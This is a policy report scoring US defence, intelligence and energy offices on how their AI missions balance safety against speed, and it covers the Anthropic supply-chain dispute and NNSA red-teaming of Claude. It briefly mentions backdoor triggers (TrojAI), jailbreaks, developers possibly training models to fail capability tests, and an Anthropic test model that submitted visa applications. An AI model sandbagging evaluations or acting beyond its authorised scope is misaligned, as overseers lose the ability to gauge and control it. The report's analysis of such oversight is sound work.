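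These provisions are strong evidence because only Congress can change them, but they take effect slowly. The standards in section 1533 are due 17 months after the memo, so the 30-day rule could bring many models into use before anyone has to assess them under the new framework. Congress also shared some of Hegseth's impatience. The act's separate framework for securing AI must consider "the risk of slowing progress", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for it.

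Section 1533 made the CDAO's mission score a close call. The head of the CDAO leads the assessment team, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws. Under the scoring rule, an office that its superiors judge on deliveries still gets a 1 if Congress explicitly gave it a defensive task. But the team sets standards for models that the Pentagon buys or builds, and its leader's monthly reports are about speed. The summary mentions a briefing to Congress but no power to stop a purchase. The team's work is therefore closer to quality control for deployment than to defence. A reader who disagrees would raise the CDAO's total to 1, which is still a failing score.

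Congress may also add a programme for reporting AI incidents and a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models, which appear in the same part of the House Armed Services Committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027. Negotiators were still working on the final act in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

### The test office and DARPA

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge new weapons under realistic conditions. Its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, and a major weapon can't normally go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. The office gets a 2 for its mission because a statute gives it the job of finding flaws, and nobody on its staff loses anything if a deployment is delayed. A stricter scorer might give it a 1, since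 the office tests whether a weapon works for American troops and gives much less attention to harm to others. It also gets a 2 for China, because its testers treat enemies as threats to imitate, and a 2 for compute, because it has no frontier compute.

The Pentagon's operational testing office lacks power. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46, on the grounds that it was doing work the law didn't require. The statute still stands, but much of what the office has written about AI is in a 2024 manual. One of the manual's rules requires the government to test a model on data independent of the contractor's training data, but the Barrier Removal Board could waive it. The office's legal power to delay programmes applies to major weapons programmes, which probably don't include a commercial chatbot on GenAI.mil. The office could still delay a missile that uses AI, but it has little power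 over the 30-day rule.

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds research through programmes that each have a manager, a budget and an end date. Its assurance programmes look for ways to show that an AI system will behave as expected. One developed defences against images altered to fool AI, and in 2024 DARPA passed the results to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Another, SABER, is building a team to find weaknesses in the military's battlefield AI by attacking it. DARPA also ran a two-year contest in which AI systems found and repaired flaws in widely used open-source software. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

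The contest is clearly defensive, since it gave software maintainers better repair tools. The other two programmes help battlefield AI survive attack, which protects soldiers but also makes the AI easier to field. The assurance work therefore gets a 1 for its mission. It gets a 2 on China because it would continue even if China's laboratories stopped work tomorrow. DARPA as a whole would get a 1 on China, because the US founded it after Sputnik to avoid falling behind in technology. Public documents show no frontier compute under these programmes' control, so they get a 2 on the third test.

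The programmes have little leverage, because DARPA can't order a service to use its tools or hold back a system that fails. In another of his January memos, Hegseth placed DARPA and the CDAO in one group under Michael, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The people who study how AI fails therefore answer to the same official as the people who have to deliver it.

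### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified military systems when Hegseth issued the memo. In February he asked the company to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. He then announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal finding four days later, on 3 March. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials called this sequence "conclusion first and justification later" in an October court filing.

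The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one as retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

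Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

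On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. The government filed its opposition on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the government can still buy it.

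Michael gave the Pentagon's side on CNBC on 20 November. "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbid using its software for battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two limits in the court case.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point that an elected government should decide how the country fights and that a commander has to know a tool will respond. But it could have met that need by buying another company's model. The designation also stops contractors from using Claude in their defence work, which looks more like a penalty. The same CNBC report says the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger, although replacing software during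 a war takes time.

The dispute is only moderately useful as evidence about the CDAO, because Hegseth made the decision. It does show that he was serious about the "any lawful use" instruction, since he gave up a leading model over it even though he had ordered the department to field the newest models within 30 days. The dispute may also deter other developers from putting limits in their contracts, though the threat is weaker for a company with many other customers. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November. A small supplier that sells mostly to the military would find it much harder to refuse.

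### The record of the fielding projects

The monthly speed reports go to two officials, so outsiders can't use them to check whether the seven projects met their July deadline for demonstrations. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and Hegseth said in January that xAI's Grok would join within weeks, the War Department reported. In July the department gave Accenture an $821 million order for work on the platform meant to supply military data to AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov. Courtney reported in April that approvals in all the services were still taking three to six months, so the 30-day rule probably fared worse.

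The Senate Appropriations Committee's November *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticized the pace, saying that military operations in 2026 had exposed "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies". The statement covers far more than AI, so it can't show that the seven projects failed, but it does suggest that a speed target alone doesn't make a large department fast.

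The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that its head, Cameron Stanley, described the mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain". This goal is also defined relative to rivals, though only in a public statement.

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration also asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is more than seven times the $6 billion minimum for the first phase of the Argonne laboratory's proposed centre. With that money the Pentagon could own frontier compute instead of renting it. But the request is part of a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass on a party-line vote, and Democrats are about to take control of both chambers, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*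 (2026).

### Does speed deter war and save lives?

The Pentagon argues that adopting AI quickly deters attack and that adopting it slowly gets troops killed. There is historical support for the second claim. In February 2005, Marines in western Iraq asked for 1,169 trucks built to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon didn't make such trucks its top purchasing priority until May 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates intervened, and troops kept dying in weaker vehicles in the meantime. People who want more testing have to accept that delay can also cause deaths.

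But an armoured truck protects the people inside it, and they can see when it doesn't work. The case for speed is just as good for AI that spots incoming drones or repairs military networks, but weaker for agents that help choose targets, because their mistakes may harm civilians. Automated weapons can also fail in ways that ordinary use doesn't reveal. The Patriot air-defence system had been in service for about 20 years when, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries running largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

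Deterrence works only if a rival can see its opponent's strength and decides not to compete. A rival can't easily see how often the Pentagon updates its software, but it can read a published memo that calls military AI a race, and may speed up its own work in response. The 30-day rule does even less to deter, because it applies to models that companies have already released to the public. A foreign military could probably get the same model on the same day.

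## The intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the hardest agency to score because it both breaks into foreign networks and secures American ones. Its defensive staff have had their own directorate since 2019, so they can be scored separately. The table uses documents dated up to 31 January 2026.

| Office | Mission | China | Compute | Total | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
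| NSA's AI Security Center, now the Super Intelligence Security Center | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Low |
| NSA's signals-intelligence side | 0 to 1 | 1? | 1? | 2 to 3 | High |
| AI security programmes at IARPA | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Low |

### One agency, two jobs

After Edward Snowden leaked NSA files in 2013, President Obama asked five advisers to review the agency. Their report that December, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, proposed moving the NSA's security side, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The advisers feared that staff who find a way into a system may not want it repaired. They also pointed out that a successful break-in gives senior managers new intelligence to read, while steady defensive work offers fewer chances to impress them. The Forest Service similarly prefers timber to birds that are hard to count. The advisers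 also thought companies and academics would cooperate more readily with a security agency that wasn't part of a spy agency.

Obama left the directorate where it was. In 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, merged the spying and security directorates under a plan called NSA21. There was a reasonable case for this, since attackers and defenders study the same networks and need similar skills. But the agency never fully carried out the plan, which frustrated staff, according to *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report by the conservative site RedState. In 2019 the next director, General Paul Nakasone, gave the defenders their own organisation again, the Cybersecurity Directorate.

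The NSA's director also commands Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and this arrangement has survived every reorganisation. The 2013 advisers wanted different people in the two posts, but Obama declined that too.

### Keep the flaw or report it?

The government uses the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. An equity here is an agency's stake in the decision. The process dates from 2010, and the White House published its current rules in November 2017.

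1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies on the review board, and they have five working days to say whether they have a stake in the flaw.
3. If they disagree about what to do, they discuss it, try to reach a consensus and otherwise vote. The board has members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, and a White House official chairs it.
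4. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the maker, within seven working days if possible. If the board keeps the flaw, it has to look at the decision again every year.

The board considers how many people use the product, how easily someone else could find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be for spying. Agencies can skip the ordinary review for flaws covered by partner agreements or sensitive operations, and the details of those exceptions are secret.

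The government has published very few figures about the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the US. It didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them. The rest were flaws that the makers had already fixed or that the agency kept secret for national security reasons.

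The other figure, from the director of national intelligence's office, covers the whole process. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new to the process and 10 had been through it in earlier years, so it had presumably held on to those 10 for a while. The public report didn't include the number of flaws the government was still keeping.

The 39 flaws and the 91 per cent figure can't be used together to estimate how many flaws the government kept that year, because the 91 per cent covers only one agency's flaws in certain products, and the 39 include old flaws from several agencies.

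Even a reliable percentage of flaws disclosed would leave out how serious each flaw was, and an agency could disclose 99 out of 100 and still do great damage with the last one. The NSA used a flaw in Windows called EternalBlue for more than five years, according to former officials. It warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its hacking tools, and Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools the next month. In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry program to more than 200,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed the repair, including some in British hospitals.

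The board was also designed for a slow pace of discovery. In the final of DARPA's 2025 contest, AI systems found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, nearly half as many as the whole government disclosed in fiscal 2023. If models start finding thousands of flaws, agencies can't discuss each one in a meeting, and whoever writes the default rule will in effect decide what happens to most of them.

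### Why the defenders get a 5

Nakasone announced the NSA's AI Security Center in September 2023. The agency set it up after a study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major security challenge, according to Computer Sweden's *NSA startar säkerhetscenter för att hålla koll på AI*. The centre was to use foreign intelligence to help write guidance on securing AI and safely adopting it in military and intelligence systems. In 2024, it and agencies from allied countries published advice on running AI systems securely. The centre's staff have no obvious stake in whether a deployment is delayed by three months.

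That would normally earn the centre a 2 for its mission. But if its staff found an unknown flaw in an AI system, the flaw would go to the board, where people who want to exploit it take part in the decision. The centre therefore gets a 1 under the first test.

Jailbreaks may fall outside the process. The 2017 rules exclude the misuse of a product's available features, and a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards could arguably count as that. If so, the NSA could keep a jailbreak secret without asking the board, or report it the same day.

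The centre gets a 2 on China. It belongs to the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which helps defence companies resist attackers "led by China and Russia", according to Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). That is a reference to China as a threat. Nakasone said at the launch that the US had an advantage in AI and couldn't take it for granted, but one remark counts for little against the centre's work. Public documents show no frontier compute under its control, so it also gets a 2 on the third test.

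The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center has little leverage because laboratories can ignore its advice. In June 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill directing it to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft, which at least shows that they saw its purpose as defensive.

NSA rewrote its *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, so the current version can't count towards the January score. The page defines security as protecting AI from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", then narrows this to attacks, theft and damage. A safety researcher might read the first part as including models that pursue their own goals, so anyone hoping to study misaligned models there should first ask whether the center covers that work.

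### The spies, IARPA and the CIA

The NSA's signals-intelligence side collects foreign communications under a 1981 executive order. Its superiors probably judge it by the intelligence it delivers, though the metrics are secret. Some of that intelligence prevents attacks, so its mission score is a range from 0 to 1. Its likely targets include Chinese laboratories. Spying on them doesn't mean that anybody judges its work by the American lead, but outsiders can't rule that out, so its score for how it is judged is a 1 with a question mark. The NSA has also bought powerful computers for decades and doesn't publish what it does with them. The signals-intelligence side fails on the total whatever its mission score, and it passes the veto only if that score is 1.

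IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, pays outside scientists to work on problems that the intelligence agencies can't solve. Its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, looked for ways to detect hidden triggers planted in trained models. A model with such a trigger behaves normally until it encounters the trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign, and then does what the saboteur wants. Another programme, BENGAL, studies weaknesses in large language models. This work would continue even if China's laboratories closed, and it needs no frontier compute. The work gets a 1 for mission, for the same reason as DARPA's assurance programmes, but IARPA can't require anyone to use its findings.

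The CIA has said publicly that it is building AI tools for its analysts, but nearly everything else on the record is speeches. Under the rule for weak evidence, it would get a 1 with a question mark on every test, for a total of 3. That total would reflect only how little outsiders know about what the CIA does with AI.

### The June order gives the NSA the threshold

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a much bigger role in overseeing commercial AI (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Trump told several departments to develop a secret process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

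The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model that gives excellent advice on growing a pathogen but is poor at hacking would fall below it.

Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The Pentagon's rule for fielding new models also allows 30 days, but those days start at the public release.

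All of this is voluntary. Trump wrote into the order that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. The NSA can therefore find that a model is dangerous and warn its developer, but it can't use the order to stop the release. Only the company, or an official with some other legal power, could do that.

The order also sets up a clearinghouse, under the Treasury and with the NSA's involvement, to find software flaws. Officials must coordinate "remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches", which is plainly defensive work. But a government that uses AI to search widely used software for flaws will also find some that its spies would like to keep secret and use. A rule requiring every flaw found through the clearinghouse to go straight to the software's maker would settle whether the clearinghouse is defensive.

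The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August officials told a handful of technology companies that they wouldn't publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies outside the meeting worried that they couldn't sensibly agree to terms they hadn't seen. Officials also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

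Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold, and a foreign service could learn which attacks the NSA considers hard. That doesn't justify hiding who may use a submitted model, for what purpose and for how long, since these terms determine whether the 30 days serve as a safety check or as early access for hackers.

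### Frontier models on secret networks

The NSA also wants to use the models. Its deputy director wants access to "all the models", which could be for testing or use. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models because of the security risks.

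A Pentagon task force spanning Cyber Command and the NSA is studying how to deploy leading models safely on the military's most sensitive networks, according to Politico's *New Pentagon task force races to bring powerful AI tools*. Its staff may do valuable security research, for example on how to stop an AI agent from copying files it shouldn't see. But their task is to make deployment possible, so by the first test the task force is a fielding mission that includes some defensive work.

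The Pentagon has barred Anthropic's products since the dispute over Claude, but the NSA found a way to use the company's Mythos model, RedState reports. The agency has also given its staff an AI assistant called "Ask Mary". Using Mythos may well have been good for security, since a model that is very good at finding flaws can help repair them. But getting around the ban also suggests that the NSA's demand for capable models is strong, and that it will not readily give one up.

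General Joshua Rudd, who became NSA director in March 2026, plans the agency's biggest reorganisation since NSA21. He wants five new organisations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, each under a mission director, and expects them to be fully working by mid-January 2027. Cybersecurity would keep its own leader. An organisation devoted to China can still earn a 2 on the second test if its job is to learn what China is doing.

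Grumaz (2026), a retired Romanian general, reports in the commentary *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital* that Rudd will rebuild Tailored Access Operations, an elite unit that hacked the hardest foreign targets. The NSA dropped the unit's name in 2016 and spread its staff around the agency. Under the plan, the unit would get a substantially larger budget and report to the director for global intelligence. It was unclear whether the five organisations would replace the existing directorates or sit above them.

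If the Security Center were under the cybersecurity director, its head would answer to somebody whose job is defence. Under the AI director, its head might be responsible for spreading AI tools through the agency, and a warning about one of those tools would be unwelcome.

### The warning about copied models

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused companies in China of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. In distillation, a copier sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate the replies. Anyone with an account can ask questions, so the copier doesn't have to break in or steal files.

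Companies therefore have to do most of the defending, by noticing when thousands of accounts ask suspiciously similar questions. Intelligence agencies can help by identifying who is behind the accounts, which a company can rarely do alone. This is useful defensive work. The advisory mentions China as a source of copying that should be stopped.

Defending against distillation, like other work against theft, also protects the American lead, so both sides of the argument about that lead can support it. But distillation is hard to separate from ordinary use, so a strict defence could mean checking every customer's identity or refusing service to whole countries. Beijing might well see that as part of a campaign to hold China back.

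### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force didn't exist in January, so its score uses documents up to early December 2026.

| Office | Mission | China | Compute | Total | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | High |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants. The NSA also has a seat.

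The force adopted its charter on 15 October and must report to the president within 120 days, by 12 February 2027. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, can extend its life or hand its work to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of a Politico report on the charter. The members must propose ways to improve the country's response to AI threats and review how laboratories tell the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Their report must also cover threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the consequences of overregulation.

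At the first meeting they commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject is unusual for a security body because it seems to include the danger of people losing control of a model.

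The leaders also warned laboratories that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, and Michael was given the job of building the reporting system. He also receives the Pentagon's monthly figures on how fast it fields new models, so he would have a reason to hope that a report of a popular model misbehaving isn't serious.

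The force gets a 1 for its mission because it has to both guard against AI risks and protect the industry from too much regulation. The China score was a closer call. Trump created the force "to ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Kupor told CNBC that the goal is "to make sure that we continue to win" and to do so responsibly, MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports. He also argued that an American slowdown wouldn't stop other countries from advancing. Clayton similarly warned about the risk of "not being first".

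These are all public statements, and the charter outranks them. Most of the charter's tasks concern threats and incidents, so the lead in AI is one goal among several, which scores a 1. Even with a 1, the force only just passes. Someone who trusts the president's announcement more than the charter would give a 0, and the force would then fail under both rules.

It scores 2 on the third test because it controls no frontier compute. It can't order a company to do anything, but its leverage is high because it answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. Those controls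 should monitor the "alignment of models" so that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Here, unlike in Hegseth's memo, alignment clearly refers to how the AI behaves.

Clayton may be better suited to this job than his remark suggests. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020 and expects AI oversight to borrow from how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Under him the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. But the SEC can take a company to court under laws Congress wrote for it, while the force has a voluntary accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

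### Can the NSA wall off its testers?

Suppose an NSA team tests a new model by having it search for flaws in a copy of an email program that thousands of companies use, and the model finds twelve unknown ones. The team now knows how capable the model is, but it also has twelve ways into those companies and into any foreign ministry that runs the same program.

Some of this is easy to restrict. The agency could keep the model on machines that only the testers can use, record every question they ask it, let an inspector general read the records, and delete the model after 30 days. Under the June order, a developer's access terms can include limits on "use", so a company could try to ban hacking with the model.

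Knowledge is harder to contain, because testers who have watched a model break into a system remember how it did so and may later take jobs on the agency's hacking side. Rudd decides the threshold, so he probably needs to see the test results. He also commands the hackers, so separating them from the testers within the NSA would not keep the results from the person in charge of both groups.

An agency can also lose outsiders' trust for years by mixing the roles. In 2006 NIST, the standards institute that now houses the government's main AI testers, approved a random-number generator that the NSA had helped design. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever chose certain constants in it could have kept a secret way to predict its output. After Snowden's leaks strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, NIST told people to stop using the generator and then withdrew it. AI laboratories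 therefore have good reason to be wary when the NSA offers to examine an unreleased model.

Defenders who are completely separated from attackers may prepare for the wrong attacks, and the NSA's knowledge of how foreign services break in is the main reason to involve it. The NSA does sometimes choose defence. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and let the company credit it publicly. Britain keeps its National Cyber Security Centre inside its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ. When GCHQ staff can't agree on whether to keep a flaw secret, the head of the defensive centre has the final say.

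The US could copy that rule without moving any offices. It would help more to require testers to report every flaw a model finds during an evaluation to the software's maker within, say, 30 days, with no vote and no exception for sensitive operations. The intelligence agencies would lose little, because they could still search for flaws with their own tools. Developers give access voluntarily, so they could ask for this term before handing over a model, though a company that has watched the Pentagon punish Anthropic may hesitate to bargain hard.

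## The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Energy Department maintains the country's nuclear warheads, runs 17 national laboratories and leads the government's main effort to use AI in science. Its offices get very different scores, based on documents dated up to 31 January 2026.

| Office | Mission | China | Compute | Total | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership of the Genesis Mission | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
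| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Low for AI |
| The NNSA's testing of AI models, if it were a separate office | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Low |

The Genesis leadership fails both rules. The NNSA is mixed on every test, so it fails the total-score rule but passes the veto rule. The third row is hypothetical because public documents don't show that the NNSA's AI testers have their own head and budget. Without those, the whole agency has to receive a single score.

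### The Genesis order

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In his order, published in the Federal Register, he said America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for anyone who wants to avoid a race. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed and work continued at full speed.

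Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, in charge of Genesis. Gil has to build the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Scientists are to use it to train foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) for particular fields of science. AI agents will explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work.

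| Days after the order | Date | What the department had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission |
| 90 | 22 February | Identify the computing available |
| 120 | 24 March | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | 22 July | Review the laboratories' capacity for experiments directed by AI |
| 270 | 21 August | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on one challenge |
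| 365 | 24 November | Report to the president, and then every year |

The annual report must cover how well the platform works, how far the laboratories have joined it, who uses it, what research it has produced, what partnerships have achieved and what further powers the mission needs. All of these topics concern delivering capability, so Gil's office scores 0 on mission.

Trump's order requires the department to vet the platform's users, protect classified data, check its suppliers and hold outside partners to strict cybersecurity and export rules. These duties help prevent theft, and a safety researcher could usefully work on them. But they protect the platform itself, and the order doesn't require anyone to test the models for dangerous abilities before scientists use them. This gap is notable because the mission's priorities include biotechnology and AI-directed experiments.

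The China score is 1 despite the language of a race. Gil's headline goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). He could reach that goal however fast Chinese science advances. Technological dominance is one of several aims, whereas Hegseth made comparison with adversaries part of how the Pentagon should measure success.

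The office gets a 0 on compute because the platform's purpose is to train and run models. Its leverage is high because Gil can allocate laboratory computing and research money, although he can't tell an AI company what to release.

### Does faster science mean a faster AI race?

Much of the Energy Department's AI work gives rival countries no reason to hurry. In October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). One will help manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, and another will build an automated assistant for a machine that separates rare isotopes. China may want the same tools if these projects succeed, but it has no reason to feel threatened by them.

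Genesis could still speed up an AI race by improving the way people build AI. A model that predicts RNA structure is very different from a frontier model, but some Genesis projects involve computing. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, leads one that aims to cut chip design time from months to minutes. The project's chips are for extreme cold and radiation, but parts of the method might also work for ordinary chips.

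At Oak Ridge, researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates variations of computer code, to the Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said some optimisation work that could take months or years had taken days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. AI companies also want faster code, because it lets them train larger models on the same chips. The department can also sign agreements with companies to share models and data. The terms of those agreements matter because if a company used federal scientific data to train a general model, the science programme would directly contribute to frontier AI development.

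The department affects the race less through its demand for chips. The three big AI machines it announced in October 2025 would have made up less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing, and companies are donating computing to the mission as well as selling it.

The most worrying link is to weapons. In its launch announcement, the department promised AI for "national security missions", systems to keep the nuclear stockpile reliable, and faster development of materials for defence. The Pentagon's plans in its January memo also rely on the platform. If the same platform serves both fusion research and weapons work, a cautious foreign military will assume the worst.

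Supporters of Genesis can fairly reply that cheap energy and new medicines are worth having whatever China does, and that some of the science will be protective, such as work on a more resilient electricity grid. But this is also a reason to drop the race language. Gil could run nearly all of the projects under an order that didn't mention a race, and he would then have less reason to hurry past a safety problem.

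### What Genesis delivered in its first year

Genesis has been good at awarding projects. The department announced its first selection on 22 July, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). By November it had started 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, a success rate of about 6 per cent, Gil told an audience, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

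The department's record on the deadlines is less clear. It has identified national challenges and unveiled the platform, but FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* gives no date for the unveiling. The goal for 21 August was to show that the platform works on a real problem, and unveiling it doesn't show that. Gil said that making scientific datasets usable by AI still needed a huge effort. The first annual report was due on 24 November, but the order requires the department to send it to the president, not to publish it.

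Both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A draft from Senate appropriators would cap funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. The department is running on last year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

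Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. That is more than five times the Senate's figure, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the companies set the value of their own contributions.

### Testing chatbots for bomb-making knowledge

The NNSA, a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, mainly looks after the nuclear stockpile. It also has staff who know which information would help someone build a bomb. An AI company can't easily hire such people, and it can't legally collect the classified facts it would need to check a model's answers. In October 2024 President Biden told the agency to develop fast, systematic tests of whether AI models add to nuclear and radiological risks. His successor has dropped much of Biden's AI policy, so that instruction is weak evidence of what the agency's superiors want now.

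The best-documented work is with Anthropic. The partnership began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent about a year *red-teaming* Claude models in a secure environment, attacking the models to find out what they could get from them. They then worked with the company on a *classifier*, a second AI system that labels conversations as concerning or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts email.

The two sides couldn't simply pool their data, because the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. They solved this in four steps:

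1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate a conversation about building weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could see.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
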